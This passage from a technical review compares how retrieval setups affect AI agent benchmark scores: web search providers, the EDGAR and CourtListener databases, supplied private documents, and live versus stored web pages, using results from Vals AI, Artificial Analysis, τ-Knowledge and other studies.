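score = average with native search + effect of Exa + difficulty of the task + error

The legal version has the same terms but predicts the odds of a fully correct answer. Neither version has a term for the agent's language model. In finance, this omission doesn't bias the estimated average effect of Exa, because all four models ran with both tools. But it leaves the differences between models in the error term, which tends to make the estimate look less precise than it is. In the legal version, leaving out a relevant factor also tends to shrink the estimated effect, but adding the term would hardly change an estimate this close to zero.

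The lack of an interaction between model and tool matters more. "Native" covers four different search tools from four companies, so Exa's gain depends on how good each company's own tool is, as well as on how well each model uses Exa. Gemini gained 4.3 points overall and Fable 5 gained 1.5. That difference could be chance, but a model with a single Exa effect can't test it. The 6.5-point gain in finance is an average for these four models, and four are too few to show what a fifth would gain. (The section on controlling for the retrieval tool gives a fuller model.)

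Keenable's first place calls for similar caution, because Vals AI tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 3.8 points higher with Keenable than with Exa, which is a fair comparison for that model. If Fable 5 gained as much, it would reach 52.3% and take first place, but it might gain nothing. Keenable's results by category are also hard to compare with those of the other search tools, because theirs pool all four models.

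### Estimating what the databases add

All four models also have scores on the original benchmarks, where they could use EDGAR or CourtListener as well as web search. The legal scores come from Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). The next table shows the four models' average scores.

| Tools | Finance (%) | Law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native web search only | 43.7 | 37.9 |
| Exa only | 49.9 | 37.0 |
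| Original tools, including the database | 54.1 | 41.6 |

The finance figures for web search are averages of the nine category scores. The legal figures are derived from the overall index score, on the assumption that it is a simple average of finance and law. This seems right because it gives Sol with Keenable a legal score of 44.2%, which matches a whole number of questions (92 of 208).

The average score is about 10 points higher in finance and 4 points higher in law with the original tools than with native search. Compared with Exa, it is 4 to 5 points higher in both fields. When finance and law count equally, every model scored 6.0 to 7.6 points higher with the original tools than with native search, and 3.0 to 5.7 points higher than with Exa.

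Fable 5 with native search trails its original finance score by about 11 points (44.8% against 56.3%) but trails its original law score by only one question. Sol with Keenable shows the opposite pattern, matching its original finance score (53.9% against 53.8%) but trailing its original law score by eight questions.

None of these gaps measures the effect of a database alone, because the original runs differ from the index in several other ways. For example, they used their own web search tool, which was Tavily in law and which Vals AI doesn't name in finance. The index therefore changes the search provider as well as removing the database. If the original provider was worse than Exa, the database raises scores by more than the gap with Exa suggests.

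The original finance agents also had a tool for looking up past share prices. Vals AI's description of the index implies that this tool was removed too, since web search was the only outside source. Agents seldom used the share price tool, but it matters for market analysis, which makes up a ninth of the finance score. If removing it lowered the market analysis score by 20 points, that would account for about 2 points of the finance gap.

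The index may use different finance questions from the published Finance Agent v2 scores. The benchmark has two private sets of 450 questions. The published scores use one of them, and Vals AI doesn't say which one the index uses. The published scores are also averages of three runs, while the number of runs behind the index is unclear.

The judges are the same in both cases, but the index may not have kept the check on legal sources. In the original study, 4.3% of runs met every requirement and failed only this check. Dropping it could therefore raise the web-only scores by a few points and hide some of the benefit of CourtListener.

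Sol also did less work in the index. It averaged $21.61 and 77 minutes per question on Legal Research Bench, but only $0.95 and less than six minutes across finance and law in the index with native search. Even if the finance questions cost nothing, the legal questions in the index averaged at most about $3. Doing less work may have lowered Sol's score, whether or not the lack of CourtListener did too.

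So neither database has a pair of scores that can be fairly compared. A proper test would run each model in the index's own harness with the same web search tool, once with the database and once without it. The existing scores suggest that the databases help somewhat, but they don't show how much.

A later result shows that such comparisons can depend on the benchmark version. Parallel's *Best AI search for agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 with Parallel's own search tool ranked first among the 14 combinations in Vals AI's update of 17 November. It scored 57.5% at $2.27 per task, compared with 53.7% at $3.48 with native search. With the original tools, Opus 5.5's scores on Finance Agent v2 and Legal Research Bench average 54.5%, so web search alone appears to do better by 3 points. But Vals AI had by then replaced Finance Agent v2 with version 2.1, on which Opus 5.5 scores 67.8%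 in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026). Using that score raises the average to 59.1%, which puts web search alone 1.6 points behind. Parallel doesn't say which version the November index used.

### Reaching the same documents by another route

Agents without EDGAR still relied heavily on SEC filings, and web search often led them to the same documents EDGAR would have given them. With native search, 54% of finance citations were to sec.gov, compared with 58% with Exa and 77% with Keenable. No other site received more than about 5%.

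Legal citations were more spread out. Justia, a free site with court opinions and statutes, received between 19% and 29% of them, depending on the tool. Cornell University's site and the official sites of Virginia and Texas were also cited often. CourtListener wasn't among the five most cited sites for any tool, but many of the opinions it holds are available elsewhere.

Removing the databases seems to lower the score by only a few points, which may be because web search usually finds the same filing or court opinion. A database would then add little to r, the chance of finding enough evidence. EDGAR may still save time because an agent can request a particular company's filings directly.

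Citation counts are only indirect evidence for this. An answer can cite sec.gov and still use the wrong year's report, and the counts weight answers that scored zero the same as correct ones. Keenable's high share may also reflect Sol's behavior, because the other tools' shares pool four models.

Web search probably supplies most of what tools contribute in law, and Drozdov and colleagues' results on the original legal benchmark also support this. Even with CourtListener available, their agents made about 27 web searches per question and only 11 case-law searches. When the researchers removed every tool and asked for an answer in one step, the average score fell by 22.5 points, and no model got more than 8.7% of the questions fully right. The four models in the index averaged 37% to 38% in law with web search alone. The comparison between the studies is limited because only Gemini 3.5 Flash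 appears in both, and the newer models may remember more law.

The models could supply much of the required information from memory. Without tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 63.0% of the available points, but it got only 8.7% of the questions fully right. All-pass grading gives credit only when every element of an answer is correct, so an agent that can supply most of an answer from memory still has to find the rest.

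Web search may be a poorer substitute on some individual questions. Grok 4.3 answered the trailer question with web search alone, without using CourtListener. It cited three authorities and earned 76% of the points, which still counts as a failure. One case can't show whether using CourtListener would have earned the remaining points.

### Adding a financial database to the same agent

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, ran a cleaner test with a different database. They gave agents 500 questions, each answered by one number from a company's financial reports. The agents had web search in both conditions, and in one they could also query a database built by the financial data company Daloopa. The scores below are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

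| Model | Web search only (%) | Web search and database (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 | 90.6 | 21.4 |

With web search alone, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 by 51 points, a result that by itself would suggest Opus 4.5 is a very poor financial researcher. With the database, the three models scored within 2 points of each other, too close to rank them.

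Much of Opus 4.5's deficit came from its web search setup. Its tool returned only snippets, while the other two models' tools could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. Opus 4.5 also did not commit to an answer on 55% of the questions, often after finding relevant information. Kim and Huang attribute about 35 of the 71 points to this behaviour. The other models' gains of 18 and 21 points therefore better indicate how much the database added.

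Even those gains probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary user. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa and drew the questions and answers from its database, so it contained every answer. The gain also depends on the model's reasoning setting. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2 scored 51.2% with web search and 80.2% with the database, a gain of 29 points instead of 18.

The type of question may explain why these gains are larger than the estimates for EDGAR. Finding the evidence more often raises the score more when *a*, the agent's accuracy with that evidence, is high. In *FinRetrieval*, an agent that finds the right entry has little left to do. In Finance Agent v2, it must often combine several filings, adjust the figures and build a valuation, so it can still fail after finding every document. The best score on financial modelling is 34.5%, even with EDGAR.

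## Private and supplied documents: what web search can and cannot replace

SEC filings and court opinions are public, so an agent that loses access to EDGAR or CourtListener can often find the same documents on the web. Many agents instead work from documents that a client or employer gives them. Some of these are public but hard to find, and others are private and not on the web. Sometimes the web also contradicts a private record, so an agent searching the web finds an answer that is wrong for the task.

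### Public documents that are hard to find

For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write tasks they might give a junior colleague. One finance task asks for an investment memo on how the International Finance Facility for Immunisation raised money for vaccines on the capital markets. Each task has about 15 to 60 criteria, such as whether the vaccine memo says that a breach of the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A judge model decides which criteria a report meets, and more important criteria count for more.

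Models normally get a set of documents with each task. Wang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, without these documents, and ran each model both with and without web search. All the documents have public web addresses, so agents with web search could in principle have found every one. The scores average 16 reports on each of 40 tasks.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the documents (%) | 61.4 | 58.2 |
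| Score with no documents or search (%) | 52.0 | 46.3 |
| Score with web search only (%) | 56.1 | 53.3 |
| Loss without the documents (points) | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Recovered by web search (points) | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 59% |
| Input tokens per report, documents | 18,445 | 31,679 |
| Input tokens per report, web search | 242,370 | 127,403 |

Web search recovered roughly half of what the models lost, but it raised the token cost of an o3 report from about 7 cents to 53 cents. Wang and colleagues say it used 4 to 12 times as many input tokens as the original documents, though their counts for o3 give a ratio of 13. They suggest that the searches brought in a lot of irrelevant text.

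Most of the recovery was in finance, where search restored 71% of o3's loss and 78% of o4-mini's. In physics it restored only 16% and 26%. Company figures may be easier to find than the right physics paper. Some of the gain from search may also come from giving the models enough material to attempt the task. Without documents, they often asked the user for missing data instead of writing the report, especially in finance and consulting.

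Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agents found the original documents, so we can't tell whether the remaining loss comes from documents the agents missed or documents they found but used badly. The criteria may also favour the supplied documents, since a good memo based on other sources might never mention the liquidity policy.

### Documents the web does not hold

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is set at a fictional bank, Rho-Bank, with 698 documents about its products, policies and internal procedures. In each of 97 tasks, an agent talks to a customer played by GPT-5.2 and makes changes in the bank's database. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state.

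Each task requires an average of 18.6 documents. Some documents name tools that the agent can't use until it finds them there, such as the one that closes a bank account, so general knowledge of banking helps little. Without the documents, the four models tested passed between 0.8% and 2.3% of the time. Two of the 97 tasks check that agents don't make things up when information is missing, and passing only those two would give a score of 2.1%.

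Shi and colleagues didn't test web search, but it could hardly help an agent legitimately, because Rho-Bank is fictional. An agent might find the benchmark's own files online, since Sierra, the company that developed it, has published them, but using them would be search-time contamination.

Agents with access to the documents could search them using BM25, an embedding model or terminal commands. Shi and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval. The table shows the average pass rate over four attempts, and the last row averages the six rows above.

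| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding (%) | Terminal (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.5 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Average | 16.8 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 31.9 |

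Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding made no significant difference, although the same change added 14 points to GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus. The collection's small size is a likely reason. Each search returned ten documents, and agents with BM25 searched about 11 times per task, so they could see up to a sixth of the bank's documents. Shi and colleagues expect the retriever to matter more when agents are allowed only one or a few searches.

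Terminal search did significantly better than both, but the terminal agents also had a file listing the title of every document, which may explain part of the difference. The other agents lacked this file. The value of terminal search depended on the model. Compared with Qwen3-Embedding, it raised Opus 4.5's score by 5.2 points and its cost per task by only 4%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gained 0.8 points, and its cost per task more than doubled, from $1.01 to $2.15.

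GPT-5.2 with high reasoning ranks first with every search tool but fifth of six with oracle retrieval. It also found fewer of the required documents than Opus 4.5 did (46% versus 62% with terminal search). Perhaps the documents it found were the most important ones. Its lead over Opus 4.5 may also be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant across all the conditions combined (p = 0.07).

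### What the right documents don't solve

Oracle retrieval brought GPT-4.1 to 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, but here the best model still failed about 60% of the time with it. For Opus 4.5, perfect retrieval would add 15 points to its best search result. Gaining the remaining 60 points would depend on how it uses the documents.

In one task, a customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account. It also requires a customer to have held a checking account for 14 days before opening savings, and the customer's other checking account is only 12 days old. So the agent has to open both new accounts before closing anything. An agent that has read all of these rules can still fail by following the customer's order.

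The simulated customers caused few of these failures. Reviewers found serious customer errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. Opus 4.5 with oracle retrieval was also unreliable, passing only 26.8% of tasks on all four attempts.

Shi and colleagues also tested agents with all 698 documents in the prompt. Every agent had the evidence it needed, as in the oracle condition, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 32.7% in the oracle condition to 11.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 33.3% to 11.1%. Both scored higher when they had to search than when they were given all the documents. Since r is 1 in both the oracle and full-prompt conditions, the whole drop between them comes from a lower a, the agent's accuracy with the evidence. An oracle score is therefore specific to the short, clean set of documents that produced it.

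Newer models score higher. In May 2026, Sierra ranked GPT-5.5 first at 37.4%, but it could use BM25, embeddings and a terminal together, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tracks scores on the Rho-Bank tasks, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. All three scores are above every oracle result in the table, although the best model still fails nearly half the time.

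Companies also use the benchmark to sell search tools. Pinecone (2026) announced that an agent using its product Nexus had outperformed agents that "use frontier models alone". Unless the agents ran the same model, that result doesn't separate the effect of Nexus from that of the model.

### Private facts that the web contradicts

Users often need private records and the web together. If someone wants dinner near a particular concert, an agent may need the web to find the venue and a merchant database to find a suitable restaurant nearby. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions that take several steps like these, written using a database of 1.35 million restaurants, shops, hotels and other businesses in nine Chinese cities.

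Three models answered the questions with no tools, then with the database, and then with the database and web search from the Chinese company Baidu. A correct answer names a business that meets every condition in the question. Completeness measures whether the answer covers the whole question, and faithfulness measures whether the retrieved sources support its claims. The last two columns are averages for the three models.

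| Tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct (%) | GLM-4.6, correct (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2, correct (%) | Completeness (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 37.9 | 13.5 |
| Database | 23.1 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| Database and web | 32.3 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 75.1 | 37.4 |

The database raised average correctness from 8.0% to 24.7%, but this gain is approximate because He and colleagues graded the runs without tools differently, checking names and details against the platform's records. Adding web search raised correctness by another 8.9 points and completeness by 7.4, but lowered faithfulness by 2.8. Faithfulness scores mean little for the runs without tools because those runs had no retrieved sources.

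He and colleagues blame the fall in faithfulness on noise from the web, but more searching could also lower it. Agents averaged 2.4 tool calls with the database alone and 3.0 with both tools. In a separate test, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 both tools throughout and raised its limit from two search rounds to five. Its correctness rose from 30.6% to 35.6%, while its faithfulness fell from 54.7% to 39.8%. More complete answers also contain more claims, any of which may lack support.

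No test used web search alone, so the results show what the web adds to private records but not how well it could replace them. The researchers also decided in advance which tool each step of a question required, so some questions needed the web by design. The 8.9-point gain depends partly on how many of those questions they included.

The database also differs from the real world. One AI agent added 17 fields to the original 12, and another then rewrote seven fields covering businesses' identities, locations and contact details to protect privacy. If an agent being tested looks up one of these restaurants on the web, it may find a different address or no restaurant of that name. Even an accurate web page could therefore lead to an answer that the benchmark marks wrong.

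He and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but they report that unstable tool use accounted for 38.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's 580 failures, a category that includes searching the web for merchant information that should have come from the database.

Web search can do more harm when it contradicts a fact in the supplied documents than when it finds nothing. An agent that finds nothing about Rho-Bank's account rules has some reason to say so, but it has little reason to doubt a plausible address that turns up in a search. Yang and colleagues misled agents in a similar way by planting false claims in a corpus.

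Telling the agent to always trust the private record would fix this on LocalSearchBench, but it could mislead real users. The merchant records date from 2025, and a restaurant that has moved may announce it first on its own website. But for a bank's current fee policy, the agent should normally follow the internal document, even if several websites list an older fee.

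## Commercial search services: changing the provider and nothing else

In most comparisons between web search and another source, "web search" means whichever commercial service the evaluator chose. These services can produce quite different scores. Parallel clearly beat Tavily at finding papers for related-work sections, and Vals AI found that Exa beat the models' native search tools in finance but had no detectable advantage in law. Measuring the provider's effect alone requires changing the provider and keeping everything else the same, including the page reader.

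### One agent with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran this experiment with three providers in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, using 100 questions from SealQA-Hard. Web searches for these questions tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. One question is how many times Blake Shelton won *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The answer is five, but many pages give his lifetime total of nine.

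GPT-5.4 attempted every question once with each provider and had up to ten rounds to answer. A search returned at most ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. To read a page, the agent had to request it, and the same page reader fetched it whichever provider had found it. Selvam and Ghosh switched off the providers' own page extraction. The providers could therefore differ only in which pages they returned, how they ranked them and what they showed of each one.

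| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with support visible before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with support found only after opening a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Search-result text per question (tokens) | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |

The scores are almost the same, but Brave's search results contained supporting evidence for nearly twice as many questions as those of either other provider. The agent tried to open pages on the most questions when it used Firecrawl, which showed the least text.

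A result counts as support here only if it makes the question answerable. Selvam and Ghosh had another model, Kimi K2.6, judge this by reading each result separately alongside the question and the correct answer. It labelled the search results and the text of opened pages separately, so the table can distinguish support that was visible from the start. A simple text match is too easy to satisfy, since a page can contain the number five without saying anything about Shelton's wins. Such a match found the correct answer somewhere in the retrieved text for at least 75 questions with each provider, and the agent still got more than 50 of those wrong.

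One of the researchers checked 180 of the judge's labels without seeing which provider each result came from, and agreed with 164 of the 174 that were clear enough to decide. That is reassuring, but the check covered only the general labels, not the specific ones for snippets and page text.

Brave's lead of 14 questions in visible support is unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 24 questions against Tavily and from 6 to 22 against Firecrawl. Differences in the agent's queries don't explain the lead. On 74 questions, the agent sent all three providers the same first query. The first results contained support for 20 of these questions with Brave, 10 with Tavily and 7 with Firecrawl.

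The length of the snippets may explain much of it. Brave adds extra blocks of text to its results, and the agent received about three times as much search-result text with Brave as with Firecrawl. Per million tokens of this text, Firecrawl returned supporting evidence for about 53 questions, Brave for 33 and Tavily for 27. But tripling the length of a snippet probably won't triple the chance that it contains the evidence, so these rates don't show that Firecrawl is the best search engine. Selvam and Ghosh didn't cut every provider's snippets to the same length, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the choice of pages from the effect of the amount of text.

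Tavily was better at putting useful pages first. Half of its supporting results were at the top of the list, compared with 13% for each of the other two. An agent that always opens the top result might therefore do best with Tavily, while one that answers from snippets might do better with Brave.

### Why the extra evidence didn't raise the score

The agent often failed to use the evidence it could see. When supporting evidence was visible before it opened a page, it answered 14 of 30 questions correctly with Brave and 8 of 16 with each of the other providers. On the Shelton question, one of Brave's snippets listed the five winning seasons, but the surrounding snippets repeated the number nine, and the agent answered nine without opening any page.

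When no support was visible in the search results, the agent still answered 16% of the questions correctly with Brave, 20% with Tavily and 21% with Firecrawl. If visible support raises accuracy from about 20% to about 50%, Brave's advantage of 14 more questions with visible support should add about four correct answers. The true gain may be lower, because questions with visible support are probably easier. A test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a gain that small.

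Many correct answers had no labelled support. With Firecrawl, the agent got 18 questions right without visible support in the search results, and opening pages can account for at most 3 of these. So at least 15 of its 26 correct answers had no single document that the judge considered sufficient. The figure is at least 8 for Brave and at least 9 for Tavily. Some of these answers may combine facts from two documents, which a judge reading one at a time would miss. Others may come from memory, but we can't tell how many because the experiment has no closed-book run.

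### Equal scores and equal tools

Providers with scores of 25, 25 and 26 could still differ in quality. The agent was right with both Brave and Tavily on 14 questions and with only one of them on 22, 11 each. Only those 22 questions affect the gap between the two providers. If each of them could as easily have gone the other way, the gap would have a standard error of about √22, or 4.7 questions, and a 95% interval of about 9 questions either way. Selvam and Ghosh get the same interval by repeatedly resampling the questions. For Brave against Firecrawl, the interval runs from Brave being 10 questions behind to 8 ahead.

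An evaluator who wants to show that two providers are equivalent has to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 3 points, and then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fall inside that margin. (The section on controlling for the retrieval tool covers how many are needed.)

The timing adds some uncertainty. Selvam and Ghosh ran all the questions on Brave, then on Tavily, then on Firecrawl, in a little over two hours on one morning in May 2026. The web changes little in that time, although 25 of the questions have answers that change quickly. A temporary fault, such as half an hour of slow page loading, is a bigger risk because it would have affected only one provider. Running each question on all three providers before moving to the next would have spread such problems evenly.

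The agent also solved different questions with different providers, even though the totals were similar. It answered only 10 questions correctly with all three providers, 12 with exactly two and 22 with exactly one. Choosing the best provider for each question in hindsight would have given 44 correct answers, 18 more than Firecrawl alone.

A real system couldn't do this without some way to tell which answer was right. Part of the gain may also be luck. An agent that gets three attempts with the same provider will usually solve more questions at least once than it would in a single attempt, and Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider only once. Running each provider three times would show how much of the 18-question gain comes from using different providers.

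### The Artificial Analysis Search Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models and services, launched a larger test of the same kind in August. Its Search Index averages scores from three benchmarks, with equal weight for each:

- DeepSearchQA has 900 broad research questions, many with lists as answers. Its score, F1, is high only if the agent finds most of the correct items and adds few wrong ones.
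- AA-Omniscience contributes 600 private factual questions from six fields.
- BrowseComp contributes 200 hard questions from the benchmark described earlier.

The model is always GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort. It has one tool to search and another to open pages, and each search returns up to ten results. It has 25 turns per question but can make any number of calls in each turn. If it runs out of turns before submitting an answer, it scores zero. Artificial Analysis also runs the model once without tools, which gives a baseline of 33.

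A filter removes search results that seem to contain the benchmarks' own questions or answers. It checks addresses, titles, snippets and the text of any page the agent opens. The signs it looks for include known hosting sites and "canary" strings, unusual text that benchmark developers add to their files to make copies easy to spot.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, if a page fails to load, the agent sees a failed tool call and has to work around it. If the search provider fails or refuses a request, Artificial Analysis repeats the request until it succeeds. The retries keep a brief outage from distorting a comparison of search quality, but they also mean that an unreliable provider doesn't lose points for failed searches. A company that needs answers at busy times would have to test reliability separately.

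On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 27 November 2026, scores with search range from 68 to 86, and even the lowest is more than twice the baseline. The table shows seven results. Cost includes search fees and the model's tokens.

| Search tool and setting | Index score | Cost per 1,000 questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, medium | 80 | $70 | 31 s |
| Perplexity, high | 79 | $66 | 29 s |
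| Brave, LLM context | 75 | $79 | 22 s |
| You.com, highlights | 74 | $67 | 21 s |
| Nimble, standard | 74 | $63 | 24 s |
| Firecrawl | 73 | $42 | 61 s |
| TinyFish, web | 71 | $9 | 57 s |

Perplexity's medium setting led the Artificial Analysis table in September, but seven results now rank above it, one of them with the same rounded score of 80. Perplexity's results on all three benchmarks and its search cost are identical in both months, so Artificial Analysis probably kept the earlier result instead of running the test again. If so, the newer results come from searches made weeks or months later, when the web had changed.

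Artificial Analysis doesn't give margins of error for these scores. A rough calculation from the number of questions suggests about 2.5 points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

The launch results also show how easily a small test can miss a difference. Firecrawl scored 73, Tavily 66 and Brave's ordinary web search 65, all with settings close to Selvam and Ghosh's. A 7- or 8-point lead for Firecrawl would fall well within the intervals from their 100 questions. The results of the two tests may also differ because of their budgets. Luna had 25 turns, which gives an agent more chance to make up for short snippets by opening pages.

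### Settings within one provider

Providers usually sell several versions of their search, and the choice of version can matter as much as the choice of provider. The next table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' launch article and its leaderboard of 31 August.

| Provider | Settings and index scores | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | web search 65, LLM context 75 | 10 |
| Parallel | turbo 67, basic 73, fast 73, advanced 75 | 8 |
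| You.com | standard 68, highlights 74 | 6 |
| Exa | fast 68, instant 68, auto 74 | 6 |
| Perplexity | low 77, high 79, medium 80 | 3 |

The best settings of these five providers score from 74 to 80, a range of only 6 points, while Brave's two settings are 10 points apart. A benchmark report that names only "Brave" therefore omits a setting that could move the agent from the bottom of the August results to near the top. Perplexity's results show that a higher setting doesn't always give a higher score.

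Settings also affect how often the agent searches. With Parallel's turbo setting, the agent made 13.6 searches per question, compared with 9.0 on basic. Each turbo search took about half as long, but the extra searches used up most of the time saved, so the average question took 19 seconds instead of 20.

Better results can also reduce the total cost. At launch, Parallel's advanced setting cost slightly more in search fees than basic ($48 compared with $45 per 1,000 questions). But the model used about 169,000 tokens per question with advanced and 339,000 with basic, so the total was $84 with advanced and $115 with basic. By September, Artificial Analysis reported much lower model costs, and the gap had shrunk from $31 to about $8. Short, relevant search results therefore save a company more when the model is expensive.

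The interface varies somewhat across settings. In its current method, Artificial Analysis lets the agent send up to three queries at once to Parallel's fast and advanced settings, along with a description of what it is trying to find. Most other providers receive a single query. Testing a product as its maker intended is sensible, but part of any advantage Parallel shows may come from the extra information in the request.

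### OpenAI's native search

Artificial Analysis also tests the search tool built into OpenAI's service. The model is still GPT-5.6 Luna, but the test differs in other ways. Artificial Analysis sends the question once, and OpenAI's system controls when and how often to search. The agent doesn't use the common page reader, and the limit of 25 turns doesn't apply. The prompt is the same as in the baseline without tools.

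The protection against leaked answers is also weaker with OpenAI. Artificial Analysis can only give OpenAI a list of sites to block, whereas it checks the text of every result from the other providers before the agent sees it. A copy of a benchmark question on an unlisted site could therefore reach the agent through OpenAI's search.

Native search might score higher than Perplexity because of a better index, more searches, a harness that suits the model, or a leak. If it scores lower, OpenAI's system may have stopped searching sooner. Artificial Analysis can't report the number of searches, because one call to OpenAI's tool can contain several queries. The leaderboard rightly marks the result as an integrated tool and harness. The result can help a developer choose between complete products, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the search engine.

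Comparing native tools from two companies is harder still, because the model changes too. On *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent news, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with OpenAI's web search and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0% with Anthropic's. *LiveNewsBench* warns that these scores can't be compared fairly with those of its other agents, which could make only five searches and open five pages per question. Comparing the two native systems with each other has the same problem, because nobody controlled how much either one searched.

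*BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether agents look for changes that may have happened since their training, uses a shared harness to avoid this. Every model gets the same prompt and the same Exa search tool, and the researchers can log each query and result. They also ran each model in its native harness, which is closer to what customers use but shows less of what the agent did.

### What a test with one model can show

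The Search Index ranks providers for GPT-5.6 Luna in one harness with 25 turns. The ranking may differ for another model, because models don't all benefit equally from better retrieval. On BrowseComp-Plus, the better retriever helped GPT-4.1 more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Poor snippets may hurt a model that answers from the first plausible snippet much more than one that checks pages carefully.

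The search budget could also change the ranking. Parallel's turbo setting makes up for some of its weaker results with extra searches, so it might fall further behind if the agent had only five searches, and the gap might close with a much larger budget. The large differences on the index, such as the 10 points between Brave's two settings, are more likely than the gaps of 1 or 2 points to remain with a different model, but only a test with several models could confirm this.

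Providers also publish their own comparisons. *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks* (Sutter, 2026) describes one that Exa ran in October. Exa used the same agent for every provider, with GPT-6 Luna as the model and up to 25 rounds of searching, and it chose each rival's highest-scoring version. As described, only the provider changed, and Exa came first on all eight benchmarks. But its lead over Perplexity on BrowseComp was only 0.3 points, and one of its clearest leads, 4.8 points, was on ATLAS, a benchmark that Exa publishes. Exa also chose the other benchmarks and the harness, and it could decide whether to publish the results.

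In September, Exa's auto setting scored 6 points below Perplexity in Artificial Analysis's test. Exa's own figures could still be right, because Exa 3.0 came out a month later and the two tests used different models and questions. Exa's announcement is a good reason for developers to include Exa 3.0 in a test on their own questions, but not to switch providers based on Exa's scores.

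## Live web or stored pages: drift, leaked answers and side effects

All the provider tests in the previous section searched the live web, so nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Pages and rankings change, and benchmark answers spread to new sites. Agents can also affect real websites. Evaluators can avoid much of this by storing web pages and letting agents search only the stored copies. But most users want a search agent to work on the live web, and stored copies may leave out some of what makes the live web difficult.

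### The case for the live web

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this case for training as well as testing. They object that using a local store means assuming it contains all the necessary information. On the web, information may be missing or out of date, search quality varies, and some sites block automated readers. An agent that has searched only clean Wikipedia passages has had no practice with these problems.

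DeepResearcher is an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It was trained to answer questions with live web search and rewarded for answers close to the correct ones. The DeepResearcher paper compares it with Search-R1, which used the same local copy of Wikipedia in training and in the test. The paper also tests Search-o1, which relies on prompts instead of search training, with both kinds of search tool. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model marked correct.

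| Test set | Search-o1, local | Search-o1, web | Search-R1, local | DeepResearcher, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57.4 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.8 | 37.7 | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 21.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 42.4 | 43.4 | 47.0 | 52.7 |

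DeepResearcher beats Search-R1 on all seven sets, by an average of 7.6 points, but the two agents used different search tools in the test. On Bamboogle, where some answers aren't on Wikipedia, DeepResearcher leads by 15.2 points, the same amount that web search added to Search-o1's score. The Search-o1 comparison also changed more than the search source, because the web version could open whole pages while the local version saw only snippets.

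Zheng and colleagues try to isolate the effect of training on the live web by comparing DeepResearcher with R1-Searcher, which they describe as trained on a local store but tested on the web. R1-Searcher scored 7.2 points lower on Bamboogle, and they attribute the gap to live training. However, R1-Searcher limited every query to English Wikipedia, which put it at a disadvantage on Bamboogle however it was trained. The restriction can't explain all of DeepResearcher's lead, since R1-Searcher also trailed by 11.2 points on HotpotQA, whose answers come from Wikipedia.

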